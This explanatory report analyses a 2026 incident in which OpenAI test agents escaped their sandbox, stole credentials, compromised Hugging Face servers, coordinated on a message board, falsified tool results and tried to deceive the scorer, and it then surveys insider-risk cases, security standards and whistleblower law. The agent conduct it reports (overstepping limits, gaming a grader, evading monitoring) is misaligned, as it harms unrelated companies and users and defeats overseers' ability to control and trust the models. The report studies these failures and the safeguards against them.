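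On 9 July, an agent got past the controls on outgoing connections. Agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider, and later used it as a base. On 10 July, one agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the board. The next day, agents combined leaked credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's infrastructure to run their own code on its servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

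Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them but couldn't identify it. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July. The company had worked out that an autonomous AI system was behind the attack and had recorded more than 17,000 of its actions, but didn't know which model the system used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

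OpenAI discovered its role in the intrusion only because agents were also attacking its research systems. A security alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Less than three hours later, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security tools. Staff began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five hours after the alert. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. OpenAI announced that it was responsible on 21 July.

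The shutdown took longer. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models that had driven the attack, and OpenAI had locked away the models. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it. On 29 July, it found one more version still running and shut it down. So even after a company-wide response, OpenAI apparently didn't have a complete list of where these models were in use.

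### Who was affected

Hugging Face suffered the most serious harm outside OpenAI. Agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, took credentials for its internal systems, and copied private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. It reported the attack to the police and, as a precaution, advised its users to replace their access tokens.

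The agents also used accounts belonging to people unconnected to the test. In late July, OpenAI counted four such accounts on four other services. The agents used one to relay traffic and prepare attacks, used another to store data, and only read from the other two. Modal confirmed that its platform was not compromised, although its customer's application was. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or products.

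For a few days, the agents that attacked Hugging Face faced fewer misuse safeguards than the people investigating them. Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted security users. Wijk and colleagues also ran into cyber filters, until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters.

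### What the agents were after

At first, OpenAI said the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that they did it mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag.

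OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received a perfect score without the attack.

The two motives overlapped. An AI analysis of a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check these results carefully. They had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes and was one of the two models involved in the attack. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the findings about motives, because they come largely from the board's own records.

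OpenAI also limited the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the text. The investigators say that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused to take part. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

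OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it didn't think the user had asked for that. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation to proceed. Claude Code's auto mode checks tasks that one agent passes to another, partly because the receiving agent may treat them as the user's requests. ExploitGym had no equivalent check, and OpenAI hadn't expected the agents to communicate.

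### Hard tasks, long runs and training

The agents caused the most trouble when they were stuck. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

Some of the 198 may be very difficult, but others probably have no solution. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. An agent that correctly concluded its task was impossible had no approved way to succeed, and these agents rarely gave up.

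OpenAI also found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to take part in the message board. This may be partly because an agent that runs for days has longer to find the board than one that finishes in an hour. Harder tasks also take longer, so the effects of difficulty and running time are hard to separate. The distinction may not matter much for safety, because testing a model's maximum ability requires hard tasks and long runs, and both made this behaviour more likely.

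About 95% of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI hasn't published how many agents it launched with each model, so these percentages don't show how much more likely one model was to attack than the other.

Training had also rewarded some of the behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its tool couldn't set the time. The agent found a way to take control of the machine, changed the time, and received its reward. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on. Missing safeguards were therefore only part of the cause, because OpenAI had also strengthened the habit by accident.

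### The comparison with production safeguards

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether the safeguards in its products would have made a difference. The results are the most direct evidence in this report that the same kind of model can be more dangerous in a mode with fewer restrictions.

| Safeguard | Status during the test | OpenAI's later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber filters | Off, to measure capability | Would have flagged high-risk answers |
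| Production setup and system prompt | Replaced by a simpler one | Compromises of infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold |
| Auto-review | Not used | Would have flagged most dangerous actions in each run examined |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Not used | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |

The filter result is the least surprising, because the test requires agents to do what the filters are meant to stop. Wijk and colleagues also thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions, though they didn't test this. But the filters would have blocked legitimate attempts at the tasks too, so turning them on would have made the test safer but useless for its purpose.

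The 100-fold figure comes from a new OpenAI evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the simple, generic system prompts it uses for research with a full production setup, meaning the product's system prompt and the software that gives the model its tools. With the production setup, the rate could drop to less than a hundredth of the rate with the research prompts.

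OpenAI's documents are inconsistent about which product showed the drop. The August summary and one passage of the technical report report it for the ChatGPT setup. A later passage reports a drop of the same size for the Codex setup and calls the experiments preliminary. OpenAI may have tested both, but it doesn't explain the difference.

It also doesn't publish the original rate, the number of runs or the model it tested. OpenAI had locked away the research model after the attack and told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The new evaluation may therefore have tested other models, in which case it doesn't show how the most persistent model would have behaved with production instructions.

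Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the specific prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues confirm that the task instructions restricted agents to the intended vulnerability, which was one clear limit the agents worked hard to get around. But without the original prompt and the production one, outsiders can't repeat the comparison or tell which instruction made the difference. The effect might also come from the software and tools rather than the instructions.

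Even a 100-fold reduction may not be enough when a company runs thousands of agents at once. If one agent in ten compromised infrastructure with the simple prompt, 20,000 runs would include 2,000 such agents, and a 100-fold drop would still leave 20. One may be enough to start a larger attack if it shares what it finds. A single agent discovered the 14 Hugging Face credentials, and hundreds joined the attack that followed. But fewer such agents would also mean less help on the board, which might never have become active. OpenAI doesn't say whether its new evaluation allowed agents to communicate, so the result could understate or overstate the risk from a large group.

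OpenAI tested Auto-review on recorded actions from a set of runs in the incident. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This is stronger evidence than an artificial example, because the actions really happened and some of them did damage.

But a recording can't show whether an agent would have stopped after a refusal or looked for an action the reviewer would accept. These agents had spent days trying to deceive a scorer they only imagined, so some would probably have tried to get around a real reviewer. Blocking a few early actions might also have prevented everything after them, because the later steps depended on internet access and on credentials that earlier agents had shared. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless actions the reviewer would have blocked, and that number would affect whether researchers could keep it on.

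The monitoring result comes from the system OpenAI was using in August, after it had studied this incident and improved its reviews to catch similar behaviour. The monitor from early July might have done worse. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the staff who received one let the test continue.

OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, and it had reason to reassure customers that its products were safer than its research environment. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the safeguards worked, because this was outside the agreed scope. The results are good evidence that the missing protections mattered and that at least some of them would probably have interrupted the attack. They don't rule out a similar incident in a product with every safeguard on, and they don't prove that the production prompt alone would have prevented this one.

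Even with these doubts, the case supports the claim about power users better than the accidents involving staff at Amazon and Meta do. The public had access to GPT-5.6 Sol with filters and production instructions, while the researchers who ran ExploitGym used it without either. OpenAI's coding staff had a compulsory sandbox and close monitoring. The testers also had a sandbox, but less monitoring, for agents that were deliberately attempting attacks. The difference came from the kind of work they were doing. However, the claim concerns the protection of users, and much of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no part in choosing to run the model this way.

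### Keeping containment and monitoring on

OpenAI's new arrangements leave the cyber filters off during capability tests and rely on containing the model instead. High-risk code must now run in isolated virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls. The riskiest tests are not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, though some can use stored copies of web pages. OpenAI also removed the package service from the research environment where the attack began.

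Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluation runs that use tools and involve a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. On 27 June, the decision was to keep the test running even though staff had confirmed that something unusual was happening. OpenAI is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

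Monitoring of this kind shouldn't lower a model's score, because it doesn't interfere until somebody stops the run. Anthropic monitored its Glasswing partners on the same principle. Containment shouldn't lower the score either, since the intended solution to an ExploitGym task involves only the assigned target. Containment could make the results more accurate. An agent that steals an answer or tricks the scorer gets credit for a task it can't do, so scores from a leaky sandbox can overstate the agent's ability.

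Production instructions are harder to combine with a capability test. A prompt that tells an agent to avoid harm might make it less likely to attempt the attack being tested. OpenAI gives no figures for how the production setup affected the number of tasks solved. If the number barely changed, OpenAI would have little reason to leave the setup out. If it fell a lot, OpenAI could use a narrower instruction that permits any attack on the assigned target and forbids everything else, although the agents in July ignored a limit of that kind. Auto-review would need to make a similar distinction, because rejecting every exploit would stop the test.

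Monitoring also depends on accurate records, and the agents tried to falsify theirs. Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in at least 96 of their roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its scorers or monitors ultimately read. The two findings are hard to reconcile, because the investigators guessed that a scorer would have used the same kind of transcript they received. The false results they found were all small, obvious experiments, but more convincing ones would have been harder to detect.

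The written reasoning was more revealing. In it, agents openly discussed their plans to deceive the scorer. OpenAI's choice to monitor reasoning is therefore sensible for models that behave like these, and the company has good reason to combine it with limits that don't depend on what a model writes.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attack's speed and autonomy were new but its individual moves were familiar. It therefore recommends conventional measures: isolating whatever runs code, giving programs as little access as possible, and using credentials that expire quickly. OpenAI had let many agents share one credential for the package service, which they used to build the first message board. OpenAI removed this credential in early July, but agents built the second board without it. Conventional measures would have helped only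 if OpenAI had applied them to every service the agents could reach.

These measures take time and money. Some tests need software packages or web pages, which OpenAI has to provide more safely. It paused part of its training after the incident, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Other companies may face similar delays and expenses. The Decoder, citing METR, reports that Anthropic's agents have also escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks. It also reports that METR has documented dozens more cases across the major AI companies of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions.

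OpenAI is also changing its training to reward agents for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If this works, an agent given an impossible ExploitGym task would have an acceptable way to finish, and a capability test could keep its hardest tasks while giving agents less reason to cheat.

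## Insider risk: theft cases, security standards and the position of staff

Nobody at OpenAI meant its test agents to attack Hugging Face, but AI companies also have to plan for employees who cause harm on purpose. Some staff have access to unreleased models, customer data and the designs of the computers that train the models. Controls on staff protect the company, the public and sometimes the employees themselves, but they also give an employer more ways to watch its staff and more grounds for suspecting them.

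### What the term covers

Strictly speaking, an insider is someone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems who could misuse that access. In practice, "insider risk" covers three situations in which harm comes through an employee's access, and in two of them the employee may have done nothing wrong.

| Situation | Who chooses the harmful act | Example | Controls that address it |
|---|---|---|---|
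| An employee steals or sabotages | The employee | A Google engineer who took AI designs | Background checks, limits on copying |
| An outsider takes over an employee's account or computer | The outsider | The tampered editor extension at GitHub | Secure sign-in, credentials that expire quickly |
| An agent does damage with an employee's access | The agent, often by mistake | Kiro at Amazon | A sandbox, narrower permissions for the agent |

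Theft by an employee, a break-in by an outsider and a mistake by an AI agent can all leave the same trace in an access log, which may show only which account opened which files. A company that assumes theft could accuse an employee whose laptop was hacked. OpenAI's logs of what its staff ask Codex to do would help to distinguish an agent's mistake from a deliberate act, but an outsider who controls the account can also type requests.

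Some controls help against insiders, outsiders and agents' mistakes. If copying a sensitive file requires a second person's approval, an insider trying to steal the file needs an accomplice or a careless colleague, an outsider has to control two accounts or fool somebody, and another person has a chance to catch an agent's mistake.

### The theft at Google

The best-documented theft is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) summarises the trial evidence. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology to his personal cloud account. While at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and later founded his own AI company. Prosecutors said he had told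 investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

In January 2026, a federal jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft after an 11-day trial, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). To convict someone of economic espionage, prosecutors must prove both the theft and that the defendant intended or knew it would benefit a foreign government or someone acting for it.

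Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a judge threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge found that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft but didn't prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. The judge upheld the theft conviction, which Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

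The ruling cut the combined maximum sentence from 175 years to 70. Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026) gives the maximum as 10 years for each theft count and 15 for each espionage count. Actual sentences are usually far shorter than the combined maximum.

Some later coverage is out of date, including China Money Network's October article, which still describes Ding as convicted of espionage. The article mainly reported that the US government had sanctioned Ding's company, as well as the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and three entities connected to that firm. The government imposed the sanctions under a 2023 law, and they don't restore the espionage convictions.

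Nothing in the public evidence suggests that an AI agent helped Ding. He finished uploading the files almost two years before Anthropic released Claude Code, and he needed only ordinary access and a cloud account. The uploads continued for about eleven months, so whatever monitoring Google had at the time didn't stop them.

### xAI's lawsuit and the arrest at OpenAI

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about Grok to a personal device before leaving for a job at OpenAI, and that he had sold about $7 million of xAI shares around the same time. xAI also said he had admitted taking files when it confronted him. Early in the case, a federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order keeps things as they are while a case continues, so it doesn't establish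 that he stole anything. The lawsuit is also a civil one, brought by a competitor of his new employer. xAI accused Li of copying the files himself and didn't blame an agent.

AI appears in a small part of the criminal case against an OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested on 9 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the Justice Department's announcement. OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room on about 30 September, roughly two days after someone installed it. Prosecutors allege that security cameras recorded the engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it. They also allege that OpenAI's security staff found a similar recorder in a bag with his identification. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The Chinese news site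 Ifeng reported in November 2026 that he had pleaded not guilty. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The complaint also alleges that someone used a chatbot account linked to his spouse to ask about making a recorder, according to Kanchwala's *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (2026). If that is correct, the chatbot was a source of information, like a search engine, and no AI agent entered a system or took a file. The saved questions are now part of the prosecution's case. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its models' weights.

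None of these cases supports the claim that people using powerful AI modes have less protection. Ding's access came from his job, and the allegations against the other two men concern copying files and entering a room. Prosecutions and lawsuits also can't show how common insider theft is, since companies may never discover some thefts and may settle others privately.

### Insiders in RAND's security levels

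The best-known security standard for AI models focuses on weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run a copy without the company's filters or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, lists 38 ways to attack weights, including bribing or extorting employees and using stolen credentials. It defines five security levels by the strongest attackers that each should probably stop.

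| RAND level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence services |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

SL3 can't stop every insider, even though insiders are placed at that level. A resentful employee acting alone has limited time and money, while one working for a foreign intelligence service may have expert help. A company would need a higher level to withstand the second employee, even if both have the same job and permissions.

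RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few controlled systems and giving fewer people access. Suppose, for example, that 100 employees can each copy the weights alone, and each has a one in a thousand chance of being willing to steal them in a given year. The chance that at least one is willing is about 9.5%. With ten employees, it is about 1%.

Requiring two people to act together can help even more. If all 100 keep their access, the chance that at least two are willing is about 0.5%, and those two would still have to find each other. This assumes employees decide independently, which would be wrong if somebody recruited several of them at once. It also assumes the approver checks the request. Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts, and a colleague who signs off routine requests all day may start approving them just as automatically.

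### What Anthropic left out of ASL-3

Anthropic uses its own scale, AI Safety Levels, whose numbers don't match RAND's. It first applied the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical knowledge make chemical or biological weapons, so it adopted the stricter protections as a precaution. These included more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to model weights.

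About a week earlier, Anthropic had changed the standard so that it no longer covered "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defined these as anyone, regardless of skill, who had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard still covered employees without such access. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

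Anthropic still promised controls against most insider risk and said it would strengthen them while preparing for ASL-4, the next level. This fits the purpose of ASL-3, which was mainly to keep weapons-related help from criminals and terrorists rather than from states with their own weapons programmes. But an employee with no link to a state could still sell the weights to a criminal group, so that reasoning doesn't fully justify excluding people because of their access.

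Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research welcomed the new protections but publicly objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. Anthropic regarded the change as minor. Greenblatt replied that nobody outside the company could tell how many employees the change excluded, and that it might be a large share if "systems that process model weights" included most research tools.

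He also pointed out that criminals commonly hack an employee and use that person's access. This is probably the strongest criticism, because organised criminals were still within the scope of ASL-3. A company that isn't protected against an employee who steals the weights may not be protected against a criminal who has taken over that employee's computer. Sign-in checks and malware detection can stop the criminal earlier, but after a successful takeover the remaining controls are much the same for both.

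Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. One reason was that a single company may be unable to meet the highest requirements. Anthropic cited RAND's view that SL5 wasn't yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Protecting weights also does little to protect other secrets. One of Anthropic's controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than eleven days, and somebody might well notice, but copying 200 megabytes of documents would take less than four minutes. Ding took confidential documents, which a company could lose even if its weights had excellent protection.

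### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with stricter duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The law covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An ordinary accident with a coding agent, such as the deletion at PocketOS, is far below that threshold.

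Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage these risks. It must cover internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also describe how the company prevents insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased weights without authorisation. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

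The law largely lets companies choose their own protections. A developer could exclude some insiders from its security standard, as Anthropic did in 2025, as long as it described its approach truthfully and followed it. Changing the standard quietly is harder, because the company has to publish and explain material changes within 30 days. Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

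SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to be right. Large developers must also offer a way to report anonymously inside the company.

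If such an employee sues over a dismissal, they must first show that the report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees considerably, since the company usually holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

But the law's list of recipients doesn't include journalists or independent safety groups. The protection is therefore narrower than AI company staff requested in a 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that they wanted companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. About half of the signatories were anonymous.

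### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a leak from authorised work with outsiders. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Mikita Balesni also worked on it. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The Wall Street Journal reported their dismissals on 1 October.

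OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It didn't disclose the violations or connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

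Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they had acted within their job mandates. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak tried to follow them as they then stood. Balesni was talking to people at other organisations about commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. They wrote that he kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing material, and understood senior people at OpenAI to support the work.

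Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. Wang said the stated reason for her dismissal was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting, and she asked to have it removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department didn't do so. She said the executive's messages appeared in her inbox without a clear label, and that she opened a sensitive one by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

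If Wang's account is right, the basic control of ending access when the recruiting ended would have kept the email private and spared her the accusation. Excessive access also contributed to other incidents, including those involving the AWS engineer's overly broad role and the powerful old token at PocketOS. Companies usually justify narrow permissions as protection against staff, but these limits also protect honest employees from mistakes and suspicion.

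Later reports added a possible reason for OpenAI's distrust. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Greenblatt (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). The company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI and deny being the source of an article in The Information about the design of OpenAI's Astra model.

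Disappearing messages are weak evidence either way. Many people use them for privacy, and they limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone. But they also prevent an employer from checking what its staff told an outsider about valuable research. Greenblatt was an outsider, but OpenAI had given him access to its records for the Hugging Face investigation. That doesn't mean he was entitled to everything the researchers knew, so much depends on what the messages contained.

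OpenAI had good reasons to be strict. A leaked model design could be worth a great deal to a competitor, and the company found the hidden recorder around the time of the dismissals. The dismissals came before the engineer's arrest, although Free Press Journal reports the opposite order, and OpenAI hasn't publicly linked the two matters. It may also have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more secrets or private details about former employees. Without that evidence, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI stopped a leak or punished people for work it had assigned them. The researchers' letter is detailed, but they wrote it in their own defence.

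SB 53 might not resolve the dispute. Wang, Korbak and Balesni worked on safety, so some or all of them may belong to the group the law protects. But their conversations with METR or Greenblatt wouldn't count as protected reports, because neither is on the law's list of recipients. A warning to a manager could count if it concerned a sufficiently serious danger and contributed to the dismissal. The researchers say they were doing their jobs rather than exposing wrongdoing, so "whistleblower" may not be the right word for them even if their account is correct.

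Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives called the dismissed researchers apparent whistleblowers in a letter to OpenAI on 29 October. According to Constantin, the members asked the company what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and requested answers by 13 November. They also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about inadequate monitoring of OpenAI's newest models during testing, months before the Hugging Face attack. The executives reportedly answered that testing needed to go quickly to avoid delaying the models' release.

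If the report is accurate, employees had identified one of the missing protections before any agent broke into Hugging Face. Sandboxes and logs cannot replace a person who notices that nobody is monitoring a test, and staff who fear dismissal may be slower to mention it. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Written rules on what staff may share, with whom and through which channels would help honest employees protect themselves and make a real leak easier to prove.
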